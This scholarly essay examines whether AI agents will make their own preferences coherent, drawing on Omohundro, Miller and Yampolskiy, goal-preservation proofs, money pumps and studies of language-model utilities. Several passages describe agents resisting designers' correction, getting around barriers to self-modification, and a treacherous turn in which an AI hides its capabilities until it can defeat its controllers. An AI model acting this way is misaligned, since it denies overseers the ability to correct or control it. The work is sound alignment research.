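Training corrects only the mistakes that a learner makes during training, and competing firms may leave a customer's mistakes alone because nobody profits from correcting them. An agent that can examine and change its own design faces neither limit. It can look for losses in situations it has never met and remove their causes before the losses happen.

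### From a noticed loss to a protected goal

The best-known argument that AI systems will correct themselves is in computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he presented at a conference in March 2008. He claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain tendencies, or drives, unless something counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of his presentation, summarizes the reasoning.

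He starts from a system that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, such as a chess-playing robot. Once the system is powerful enough, one of its possible actions is self-modification, a change to its own goals, decision rule, code or other parts. A better search algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it may be worth more than any single move. But a change that accidentally altered the robot's goal would spoil every later game, so the robot has reason to study its own design carefully before changing anything.

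The robot also has reason to state its goal explicitly if its designers left it implicit in a complicated algorithm. If the robot looks ahead, it can see that later versions of itself will make changes too, and that those changes will serve its present goal only if that goal is clearly stated. If it has conflicting goals, such as playing both chess and checkers, it must decide how to trade one off against the other. The result is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

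Omohundro then relies on a coherence argument from economics, which holds that an agent can lose resources for no gain if it does not maximize the expected value of some utility function. His example is a traveler who wastes time and fuel because of circular preferences among three cities. Competition and natural selection discourage such preferences, but only when a rival is already exploiting them. A system that studies its own design can consider every weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet, and Omohundro expects it to remove them all if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

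Once the system has an explicit utility function, it will protect that function from change. A book-loving agent that let an arsonist alter its goal might end up burning books. Omohundro names three exceptions, which he considers odd. A utility function might refer to itself, so that the agent scores best by changing it. A very large function might take up so much storage that the agent would delete parts it didn't expect to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a taste for revenge and show it to its opponent to make its threat to retaliate credible. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds bargains made under pressure, such as a defeated military system accepting new goals that preserve some of its old ones rather than being destroyed.

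The argument explains why an agent would want to remove an inconsistency, but it doesn't establish which preference the agent should give up. The traveler could stop driving in circles by dropping any one of the three preferences, and all three are the traveler's own. When the inconsistency is over time, however, the agent favors the ranking it holds when it makes the change, so on Monday it prefers Monday's ranking.

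For a hyperbolic discounter, protecting the utility function is different from protecting what the agent wants, though Omohundro treats them as the same. The agent could copy its discount formula, 1/(1+t), perfectly into its later self, and that self would still take the 16 on Tuesday, contrary to Monday's ranking. To preserve that ranking, the agent has to change the formula.

### Rewriting the discount function

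Miller and Yampolskiy start from Omohundro's point that an agent may gain by changing its utility function if the change improves how others behave toward it. For example, an agent open to blackmail might give itself a visible dislike of giving in. Miller and Yampolskiy reason that an agent with time-inconsistent preferences can regard its later selves as other agents, and may change its own preferences to influence what those later selves do.

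Their repair replaces the weight 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of days since the change. If the agent makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday.

| Agent on Tuesday | Value of 16 that day | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | the 16 |
| Rewritten on Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | the 30 |

The rewritten agent has the same values on Tuesday as it had on Monday. Each day, t falls by one and m rises by one, so a reward on any given date keeps the same weight. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time-consistency. The agent has no regrets on Tuesday, unlike one that had bought an unbreakable claim to the 30.

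The change affects other choices too. The original agent always needs at least 32 tomorrow to give up 16 today. Thirty days after the rewrite, the new agent would give up the 16 for anything above about 16.50 the next day, because it still uses the weights it assigned to those dates a month earlier.

The timing of the rewrite also determines which preferences become permanent. If the agent had waited until Tuesday morning to rewrite itself, m would be zero that day and it would take the 16. It would be just as time-consistent from then on, but it would keep Tuesday's ranking of the two payments.

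Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the agent must object to its later self's choices, almost by definition. A utility function includes the weights the agent gives to different dates. If the agent were content for its later self to use other weights, its utility function would not be the one they described. They are right, but this doesn't show that the objection is strong enough to act on. For this choice alone, Monday's agent would give up at most 2 for the rewrite, the same as for an unbreakable claim to the 30. For choices where its preference would not reverse, the rewrite is worth nothing. An agent would therefore need to expect many reversals, or a few with large losses, to justify giving up much for a rewrite.

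### Reasons to leave the flaw in place

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not repair itself, or might not do so at first. The simplest is that it may be unable to. Its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, perhaps because they thought they had got the function right. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would stop a capable system, which would look for ways around them. It might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or run a new layer of software on top of its own code and change that layer instead. But if the escape takes a long time, the agent has to stick to its plan, and a naive hyperbolic discounter might keep putting off the start until the next day.

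An agent may also not want to correct itself. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes how charitable people put strangers before their families. This person might refuse to remove the dislike even if they could, because they would have to stop minding neglect by someone they love. An AGI with several goals may likewise accept a conflict between them because the only way to end it is to abandon one. This example concerns conflicting tastes and applies to discounting only if the agent values its impatience for its own sake. Monday's agent, which wants to wait for the 30, has no obvious attachment to Tuesday's preference for the 16.

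Rewriting is also unnecessary if the agent can bind its later self by other means. Besides ordinary commitment devices, Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might deliberately make its later self less intelligent, poorer or less well informed. The later self would know what the earlier self wanted, that their preferences mostly agree, and that the earlier self was better at making decisions, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a much worse mistake of its own. The method fails if the later self meets more kinds of situations than the earlier one could leave instructions for, and a weakened agent may make other poor decisions. The agent also keeps its original weights, so its old choices could return if the binding failed.

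An AGI under human control might postpone repairing its discounting to hide that it can change itself. Miller and Yampolskiy connect this to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to defeat the people who control it. An agent that has not yet made the repair may be poorly suited to this strategy, because it would have to forgo rewards now for a much larger one later and might abandon the plan before then.

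They also consider an AGI that arises from an intelligence explosion, a very rapid increase in an AI system's abilities. Because the universe is expanding, every nanosecond of delay puts some resources out of reach forever, so the AGI might capture resources first and repair its preferences later, even if the repair took only a few nanoseconds. This requires enormous stakes, since most agents would sacrifice almost nothing by making such a quick repair immediately.

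The last obstacle is that the new formula needs a clock. Under relativity, less time passes for an agent that travels near the speed of light or stays close to a black hole. A copy sent to another solar system would return with a smaller m than the original and might prefer different trade-offs. An agent only partly bound by the change could also travel to alter its own weights, and its earlier self would have to anticipate this. A fully rewritten agent would have no reason to do this, because it would share the earlier self's ranking.

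A simpler mistake, starting the clock at the wrong time, could do more harm. In discussing relativity, Miller and Yampolskiy describe the clock as counting from the AGI's creation, not from the rewrite. If the agent was created 100 days before that Monday, this clock would give Tuesday and Wednesday almost equal weights. The change would therefore preserve Monday's ranking only if the agent rewrote itself on its first day.

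### Proofs that agents keep their goals

Omohundro argued informally that an agent will protect its goals, and other researchers later proved versions of this claim. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, studied an agent that chooses at every step both an action and the policy it will use from the next step on. He proved that the agent always keeps its current policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and the agent switches policies only for a strict improvement.

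The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a new policy had a higher expected value than the current one. It would then also have a higher expected value after at least one possible next observation. But the current policy already chooses the option with the highest expected value at that point, so no policy can have a higher one. The argument assumes that the agent will judge its options at the next step by the same relative weights it uses now. A constant discount factor guarantees this because it shrinks the value of both policies by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change.

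Earlier in the paper, Hibbard allows other discount functions, including a moving window of fixed length, which makes an agent time-inconsistent. For the proof about self-modification, he switches to constant discounting, which simplifies the equations. He concludes that the agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting, but he has shown this only for a form of discounting that gives the agent no reason to change either.

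Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped Hibbard's condition that the agent switches only for a strict improvement. They proved that any policy the agent later adopts will serve its original goal equally well, even if the agent breaks ties at random. They also compared three types of agent and showed that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

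| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Predicts that a rewrite will change its later actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Not necessarily | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function by typing a command. The hedonistic agent changes the function so that it gets maximum utility whatever happens on the board. The realistic agent sees that a later self with no interest in chess would win fewer games, so it leaves the function unchanged.

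Everitt and colleagues also assume a constant discount factor. If the realistic agent has hyperbolic weights instead, it predicts on Monday that its unchanged self will take the 16, which is worth 8 to it now. If it changes its weights, its later self will wait for the 30, which is worth 10 now. It therefore rewrites itself, for the same reason that the chess player leaves itself unchanged. Its new weights are time-consistent, so it then has reason to protect them.

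An exponential discounter ranks the 16 and the 30 the same way on both days, so changing its discounting would either leave its choice the same or make it worse by its Monday preferences. The proofs therefore show that a time-consistent agent with foresight will stay consistent, but not that an inconsistent agent will become consistent.

Like the naive hyperbolic discounter, the ignorant agent does not take account of how its later self will choose. The naive agent believes on Monday that it will wait for the 30 with or without a rewrite, so the rewrite seems to add nothing.

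The proofs also assume a great deal about what agents can do. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can make any modification at any step and knows exactly what the effects will be. This is a cautious assumption for proving that an agent will leave itself alone, because an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong. But it is too generous for arguing that an agent will repair itself, since a real agent may not be able to make the repair. A later section covers how far AI systems can now edit themselves.

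A realistic agent's stability can also be a problem for its designers. Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist correction of a goal they specified wrongly. If the designers want its utility function to change as it learns, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also turn off exploration, because trying new actions usually lowers the reward it expects. An agent that had locked in Monday's weights would be just as reluctant to let anyone change them, including designers who wanted it to be more patient.

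### Putting the repair off

Even an agent that knows about its flaw and can remove it may never do so, because the decision to repair is itself a choice between a cost now and benefits later. Suppose that a rewrite costs 10 on the day the agent makes it and yields 3 on each remaining day, perhaps by preventing bad trades. The agent gives all future amounts half the weight of present ones, like the consumer in Laibson's example. If n days remain after today, the agent compares two plans:

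- Rewriting today is worth −10 + 1/2 × 3 × n = 1.5n − 10.
- Rewriting tomorrow is worth 1/2 × (−10 + 3 × (n − 1)) = 1.5n − 6.5.

However many days remain, the agent values a rewrite tomorrow 3.5 more than a rewrite today. In its present valuation, waiting halves the cost, which saves 5, and loses one day of benefits, worth 1.5. With 30 days left, it values a rewrite today at 35 and one tomorrow at 38.5, so it postpones. The next day it makes the same comparison. A naive agent believes each time that it will act tomorrow, and it keeps postponing until four days remain. By then even a rewrite tomorrow has negative value to it, and it drops the idea. Doing the work on the first day would have brought benefits of 90 at a cost of 10.

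A sophisticated agent predicts when its later selves would act and compares rewriting itself today with waiting until then. Delaying saves 5 but loses 1.5 a day, so it will wait up to three days but not four. It knows that a later self with seven days left will act, because that is the last day on which the rewrite is worth making. Working backward, it acts when 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 or 27 days remain. If it starts with 30 days left, it waits three days and then rewrites itself. It ends up with 71 instead of the 80 it would have earned by acting at once, while the naive agent gets nothing.

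The naive agent postpones because the cost is large compared with one day's benefit. With these weights, it would act at once if the rewrite cost less than 3. Editing one line of code might cost far less, but under Omohundro's own argument the agent must first study itself thoroughly, which could add a lot to the cost. An agent that makes decisions more often may also postpone more. If it reconsiders every hour and favors only the present hour, waiting still saves 5 but loses only 1/24 of a day's benefits. The agent would then make the rewrite immediately only if it cost less than 0.125.

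People face a similar choice, and many decline to bind themselves. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that restricted access to their own money, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, argues that the theory predicts far more demand for commitment than economists observe. In his model, demand depends on how much the value of people's time varies, how much delay harms them, how naive they are, and the cost of the commitment. He finds that the perceived benefits are often smaller than the costs. Uptake can also be a poor sign of foresight. In another Philippine trial, 27% of people offered a savings plan with regular installments accepted it, according to *When Commitment Fails*, a summary by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action.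 The trial's paper, of the same title, reports that 55% of clients defaulted on the contract, although they had chosen the penalty themselves. People who seemed to understand their own impatience were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. The paper suggests that people who only partly understood it chose penalties too small to change their behavior.

An artificial agent could make the same mistake. Suppose on Monday the agent underestimates how much it will want the 16 on Tuesday and sets itself a fine of 0.50 for taking it. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 15.50 after the fine, and the 30 is worth 15. The agent takes the 16 and pays the fine, which leaves it worse off than with no commitment. If it had set the fine above 1, it would have waited for the 30.

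Some of the reasons people avoid commitment would not apply to an agent that can rewrite its discounting. A contract prevents impulsive changes of plan, but it also prevents sensible ones, which is a serious drawback when people can't predict how busy they will be. An agent that has rewritten its discounting can still respond to news. If the payment on Tuesday unexpectedly rises from 16 to 25, the agent values it at 12.50, compared with 10 for waiting, and takes it, as Monday's agent would have wanted. An agent bound by contract to wait for the 30 could not switch. The human evidence is therefore more informative about agents that must bind themselves from outside than about agents that can edit their own preferences.

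### Repairs by an agent that makes mistakes

The proofs by Hibbard and by Everitt and colleagues concern agents that always choose the best available option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that choose slightly worse than perfectly. They use the same model but let the agent's first choice, which includes the choice of its next policy, fall short of the best by at most ε. Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts them exponentially by a factor δ.

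They prove that by step t, the expected loss in value from that step on can be as large as the smaller of ε/δ^(t−1) and 1/(1−δ). A loss of x at step t counts as only δ^(t−1) × x from the first step. The agent's first choice can lose at most ε by its own reckoning, so x can be as large as ε/δ^(t−1). The loss also cannot exceed 1/(1−δ), the most reward that an agent can collect from any step on.

| Step | Largest loss, δ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 | Largest loss, δ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 |
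|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 10 (everything) |
| 500 | 1.5 | 10 (everything) |
| 918 | 100 (everything) | 10 (everything) |

An agent with δ = 0.99 might adopt a policy that acts perfectly for 917 steps and then never collects another reward. Valued from the first step, the lost rewards are worth just under 0.01, so the policy counts as nearly optimal. With δ = 0.9, the losses can begin after only about 67 steps. In both cases the agent locks in a bad policy at a time when the damage looks negligible. Its preferences never reverse, because at every step it would rank collecting the rewards above losing them. An agent that cannot modify itself, and whose choices stay within ε of the best in every situation, never loses more than ε from any step on.

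Bad luck can have a similar effect much sooner. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that adopts a policy that fails only after a particular first observation. In the printed example, the failure follows the common observation, which would make the expected loss far larger than ε, but the arithmetic works if it follows the rare one. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, the rare observation has probability 0.0001 and the failure causes a loss of 99, so the expected loss is 0.0099. Because this is less than ε, the agent may accept a small chance of losing almost everything from the second step on.

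The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this badly. They concede that the deterioration doesn't matter to someone who cares only about discounted reward, because it happens when the rewards have little weight. It matters if the designers care about the distant future and added the discount factor to make planning easier.

They also examine agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factors. Self-modification makes these agents no worse over time, because they keep choosing correctly by their own standards and have no reason to adopt a policy they consider worse. But a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent can lose 2 out of a possible 100 from an error of 0.01 in its utility function. The same size of error in its beliefs can lead to a loss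 of up to 99.5 by their formula, which may overstate the worst case by a factor of two.

Tětek and colleagues assume exponential discounting, so their bound doesn't cover a hyperbolic agent deciding whether to repair itself, but part of their reasoning can be adapted. If the agent weights a loss t days away by 1/(1+t), an agent willing to overlook a loss of 0.01 today might also overlook a loss of 1 on a single day 99 days away. The size of the loss it would overlook grows linearly with the delay, not exponentially. Their upper limit for an agent that lives forever has no equivalent here, because the sum of hyperbolic weights grows without limit.

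The repair itself could contain such a mistake. Suppose that on Monday the agent adds m to its formula, but a programming error makes m go to 1 and stay there. On Tuesday the agent values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits, and the repair seems to have worked. Ten days after the rewrite, it must choose between 16 that day and 22 the next. Five days earlier it preferred the 22, but now it values the 16 at 8 and the 22 at about 7.33, so it takes the 16. Monday's agent would have wanted it to wait, but would have valued the difference at only 0.38, so it had little reason to spend time looking for the error.

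## The case that an agent can avoid losses without becoming coherent

Yudkowsky and Omohundro both start from the claim that an incoherent agent will lose things it values. Those losses could lead training, or the agent itself, to correct the incoherence. Several philosophers and AI researchers dispute that incoherence will cause such losses. They argue that an agent can remain incoherent, in the sense of violating the standard axioms of decision theory, and still turn down every losing trade.

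### What the theorems prove

People who argue that incoherent agents lose often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. According to the theorem, the agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

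- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or values them equally.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

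*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Elliott Thornley's criticism of how AI researchers use such results. The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms, but it involves no trades or losses and leaves open what happens to agents that break them. Thornley finds a similar gap in other commonly cited theorems. Dutch book theorems do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict the probabilities an agent can assign to events, not its preferences over outcomes. The complete class theorem concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that agents need them. Thornley also argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness when he tried to derive expected utility from the absence of weaknesses.

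Money pump arguments are supposed to show how breaking each axiom leads to a loss. But they rely on assumptions about how an agent responds to a series of offers, and an agent might not respond that way.

The axioms also concern only one ranking at one moment, so a naive hyperbolic agent can satisfy all four every day and still pay the trader 2 for nothing.

### Refusing a loss without ranking the options

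Suppose someone has no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains. If they valued the two equally, adding free breakfast to the week by the sea would make them prefer it. If their preferences are incomplete, they may still have no preference between the sea with breakfast and the mountains, even though they prefer the sea with breakfast to the sea without it.

A trader can try to exploit this. The person has a booking for the sea with breakfast and accepts a swap for the mountains, since they don't prefer their current booking. For the same reason, they then accept a swap for the sea without breakfast, so they have lost the breakfast and gained nothing.

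The person's preferences did not force them to accept either swap. Thornley proposes that such agents should never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the sea with breakfast, the person refuses the sea without it and keeps the mountains, which leaves them no worse off by their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen has turned this idea into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

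Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive preferences. Suppose the agent gave up X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept X.

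The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published a book-length defense of money-pump arguments in 2022, accepts the principle that an agent's choice should depend only on what lies ahead, which rules this out. Under that principle, someone who holds the mountain booking should treat the offer of the sea the same way however they got the booking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the success of the rule counts against the principle. The dispute affects the other axioms too, because Gustafsson uses completeness in his arguments for all of them.

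Predictions about AI depend less on whether the principle is a requirement of rationality than on whether real systems will remember what they turned down. The guarantee also covers only offers the agent foresees. If the mountain hotel unexpectedly closes, the person must choose between the sea without breakfast and no holiday. Both are worse than what the person gave up, so the rule permits neither. A sensible person would make an exception, but a trader who could arrange the closure could then use that exception to get the breakfast.

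### Unexploitable but not time-consistent

A hyperbolic discounter can also avoid exploitation without fixing its preferences. The sophisticated agent does this by refusing Monday's offer, but it still ends up with the 16 instead of the 30. Miller and Yampolskiy note more generally that an agent that can't commit itself may find some outcomes out of reach because its later self would disobey the plan. The sophisticated agent ends up 2 worse off by Monday's weights, but nobody gains that 2, so someone looking only for money pumps would miss the loss.

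A naive agent could protect itself by refusing to pay to return to an option it has paid to leave. It would pay 1.50 for the claim to the 30 on Monday, refuse to reverse the trade on Tuesday and collect the 30. But if it has made no trade and chooses between the two payments on Tuesday, the rule doesn't apply and it takes the 16.

| Agent | Fees paid to the trader | Payment received after the trades | Payment chosen on Tuesday with no trader |
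|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Naive, with the rule | 1.50 | 30 | 16 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Rewritten on Monday | 1.50 | 30 | 30 |

The last three agents all avoid the money pump, but only the rewritten one is time-consistent. Being unexploitable is therefore a weaker property than being time-consistent, and pressure to stop losing money to traders could produce any of the three agents.

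The rule is also harder for a hyperbolic discounter to follow than Thornley's rule is for the holidaymaker. On Tuesday the naive agent values the reversal at 16 − 0.50 = 15.50 and the 30 at 15, so following the rule means acting against its current preference. Something has to make it obey, so the rule works like a commitment device. Training could install such a rule by penalizing round trips, leaving the discount function unchanged.

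The narrow wording also leaves a loophole, because the trader could offer 15.99 instead of 16 on Tuesday, and the agent would not be returning to the same option. Thornley's broader rule closes the loophole but assumes that preferences stay the same between offers. On Tuesday the agent can keep its claim to the 30, with 1.50 already spent, or buy back the 16. Both are worse than its original claim to the 16 by Tuesday's ranking, so the rule permits neither. The agent may keep the 30 if it uses Monday's ranking, under which that choice is worth 10 − 1.50 = 8.50 against 8 for the option it gave up. The rule therefore works only if the agent goes on using Monday's ranking on Tuesday, at least for options it has traded, which is already a limited form of time-consistency.

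### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument about AI into three claims and rejects all of them: that advanced AI will avoid being exploited, that an agent that avoids being exploited must act as if it maximized expected utility, and that knowing an AI acts this way helps people predict what it will do.

Bales points out that successful institutions often remain exploitable. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the weakness rarely causes large losses or the method has other advantages. Greater intelligence may not make an agent coherent either, because an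 agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

Bales then asks whether fixing the weakness is worth the effort. A weakness does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. In the example of the 16 on Tuesday, a trader has to learn the agent's discount function, be present on both days and find a Wednesday payment between 24 and 32. Lying to an AI system would be easier, and it works on perfectly coherent agents too. Developers could also put the effort of making preferences coherent into something else, such as teaching the system to understand financial markets.

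Building a coherent successor has a further drawback for an AI system with the circular taste in fruit described earlier, which includes preferring quinces to apples. A successor without the circle has to lack one of the system's preferences. If it ranks apples above pears and pears above quinces, it will pay to exchange a quince for an apple, and its maker will regard this as paying for something worse. Inconsistency over time doesn't create this problem in the same way, because the agent has a single ranking on Monday and gives up nothing it wants that day by preserving it.

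Bales thinks the argument that avoiding exploitation requires maximizing expected utility fails because nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest anyone has come is a case where an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some disaster, a penny to remove a 1% risk, and so on, however small the risk. This may be unwise, but each payment reduces its risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Bales accepts that money pumps exist for the other three axioms, including the one for completeness that Thornley rejects.

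Bales still expects the pressure to push AI systems toward behaving like expected-utility maximizers, particularly in situations that arise often or where exploitation would cause large losses. This view is close to Yudkowsky's and fits the calculation for the two-action learner.

### Behavior and the preferences behind it

Bales objects to the claim about prediction because people can describe any behavior as maximizing expected utility. Shah made a similar objection in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. As Grace reconstructs it, one can always write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, where a situation includes the whole history up to that point. A robot that twitches on the floor then maximizes its utility. So does the naive agent that pays the trader 2, if its utility function gives 1 to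 buying the claim on Monday and selling it back on Tuesday.

Grace replies that an argument can change how likely a behavior is without ruling any behavior out. She adds that coherence arguments apply to behavior together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying a conversation. The second is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their conflict and drive off.

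Grace gives the example of an AI assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evenings alone, when it could have had the whole day for $5. It might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it decides. She expects such changes to make an agent more recognizably goal-directed, because it would waste less effort working against itself.

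Her reply relies mainly on chosen coherence. The assistant corrects itself because it notices a conflict among its own preferences, cares about it and can change. A trainer who scores only behavior does not respond to a conflict that never affects the score. But a trainer doesn't need to know what the assistant wants. If the score includes the user's money, the $6 membership scores lower than the $5 one even if the assistant enjoys negotiating.

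Grace describes an AI system that faces only outside pressure to change. It consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. It has no internal conflict to resolve, and like Strotz with his birthday champagne, it can keep its plans. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the system pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change the system. The change would correct a disagreement between the owner and the system, each of which may be coherent.

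Grace also doubts, in a footnote, that a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. According to AI Impacts, such a creature could conclude that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges it approved of. A hyperbolic discounter has a better reason to object, because its Monday and Tuesday selves agree that having the original claim and 2 less is worse than having the original claim with no loss.

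Shah answered Grace's reply, which she had posted on an online forum, by saying that she had mistaken his target. He agreed that an agent that already cares about fairly simple things faces pressure to pursue them consistently. He denied that intelligence alone implies caring about anything, and said it is at least questionable whether expert systems and GPT-3 do. Grace then distinguished weak goals, meaning some drive toward something at least some of the time, from strong goals, meaning the consistent and effective pursuit of outcomes. The two largely agreed that coherence arguments concern the step from weak goals to strong ones, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace had already noted that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent, although computers have learned some things much faster than people did.

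In the same discussion, Ngo also objected that Grace relies on internal preferences but doesn't define them without going back to behavior. He compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Health points are useful inside the game and have something to do with real health, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a sound system of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but still didn't think it would help them design organs.

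The same difficulty arises with discounting. Lamont and colleagues tested a simulated planner whose discount function was a formula in the program, so anyone could check whether it was hyperbolic. A network that learned its behavior from data might contain no such formula. If its inconsistency showed only in its pattern of choices, Grace's distinction between looking coherent and being coherent would be hard to apply.

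### What coherence costs a limited agent

Even an agent that would benefit from coherence may not have the computing power to achieve it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by the economist Modibo Camara. An agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time for some simple utility functions, but not for many others. In those cases, it must either settle for approximations that may break the axioms, or satisfy the axioms but give up on getting close to the best choice by its original utility function.

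The difficulty grows quickly when the value of one item depends on which others come with it. With 50 items, there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible collections. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 13 days for one decision, unless the values followed a pattern that allowed a shortcut.

This problem concerns coherence across all possible choices, and it gives little reason to expect hyperbolic discounting in particular. Multiplying a reward by 0.9^t takes about as much computation as dividing it by 1+t. The exponential agent may even need less, since it can rely on its later self to carry out the plan, while the sophisticated hyperbolic agent has to predict what each later self will do.

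Limited computing power can make an agent abandon its plans. A chess program may choose one line of play, search further on its next turn and switch to another, even though the opponent made the move it expected. The program has received no new evidence, but it has worked out something it didn't know before. Its goal hasn't changed, so a commitment device that bound it to its first plan would make it play worse.

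One reply to the argument that coherence takes too much effort is that the pressure toward it can matter even if no agent becomes perfectly coherent. Grace points out that the strength of this pressure depends on how hard reform is, which depends on the machinery available. Correcting a single discount formula might be easy, but an agent that wanted to check every preference against every other would face Camara's problem.

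Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead build systems that, like tools, are coherent only within each task. Giving the system a different reward for each task isn't enough, because if it adds up the rewards and earns 10 for easy tasks and 4 for hard ones, it has a reason to persuade its user to assign easy ones. They propose a system that ranks outcomes fully within any fixed schedule of tasks but has no preference between different schedules. It would then keep its plan during a task without wanting to prolong the task. They admit that it is unclear how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

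### Knowledge of oneself and knowledge of the world

Some participants in online debates about AI risk argue that becoming capable and becoming coherent are different projects. People get more done by studying, earning money and making useful contacts, which depends mostly on knowledge of the world. To resolve their inner conflicts, they have to understand and change themselves, which can take much of a lifetime without making them more effective. An AI system with limited computing power would also have to divide its effort between the two projects. It would start at a disadvantage in becoming coherent, because learning from enormous amounts of data leaves a network with a tangle of habits that it acquired before it could examine them.

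The main reply is that long tasks require consistency from any system that carries them out. If a system has a 1% chance of dropping its plan at each step, it finishes a task of 100 steps 37% of the time and a task of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. A developer who selects systems for finishing long tasks will end up with systems that rarely drop their plans. Some sceptics find this plausible but note that it concerns a single run of the system. The same network could pursue one aim consistently today and a conflicting aim tomorrow if each task supplied its own goal.

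Training can also teach a system to keep its plans without self-knowledge, but an agent that wants to make itself coherent needs it, and so has a harder task. Miller and Yampolskiy's repair adds one term to a formula, but a network whose impatience came from thousands of learned habits would have no formula to edit.

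## How consistent today's trained language models are

If training imposes coherence, the language models that companies release should show it. Researchers have tested for it with methods from economics and psychology, asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers or how much money it would give up to be paid sooner. Most of these studies test whether choices made at about the same time are consistent with each other. Fewer concern time, and their results are harder to interpret.

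### Choices that fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported the best-known evidence that coherence grows as models become more capable. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, to say which of two outcomes they preferred. They put each question in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to choose the most informative ones.

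They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², since a model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. The model is predicted to choose x over y with probability Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model is predicted to choose x 84% of the time. The preferences count as coherent if one set of utilities predicts the choices across all pairs.

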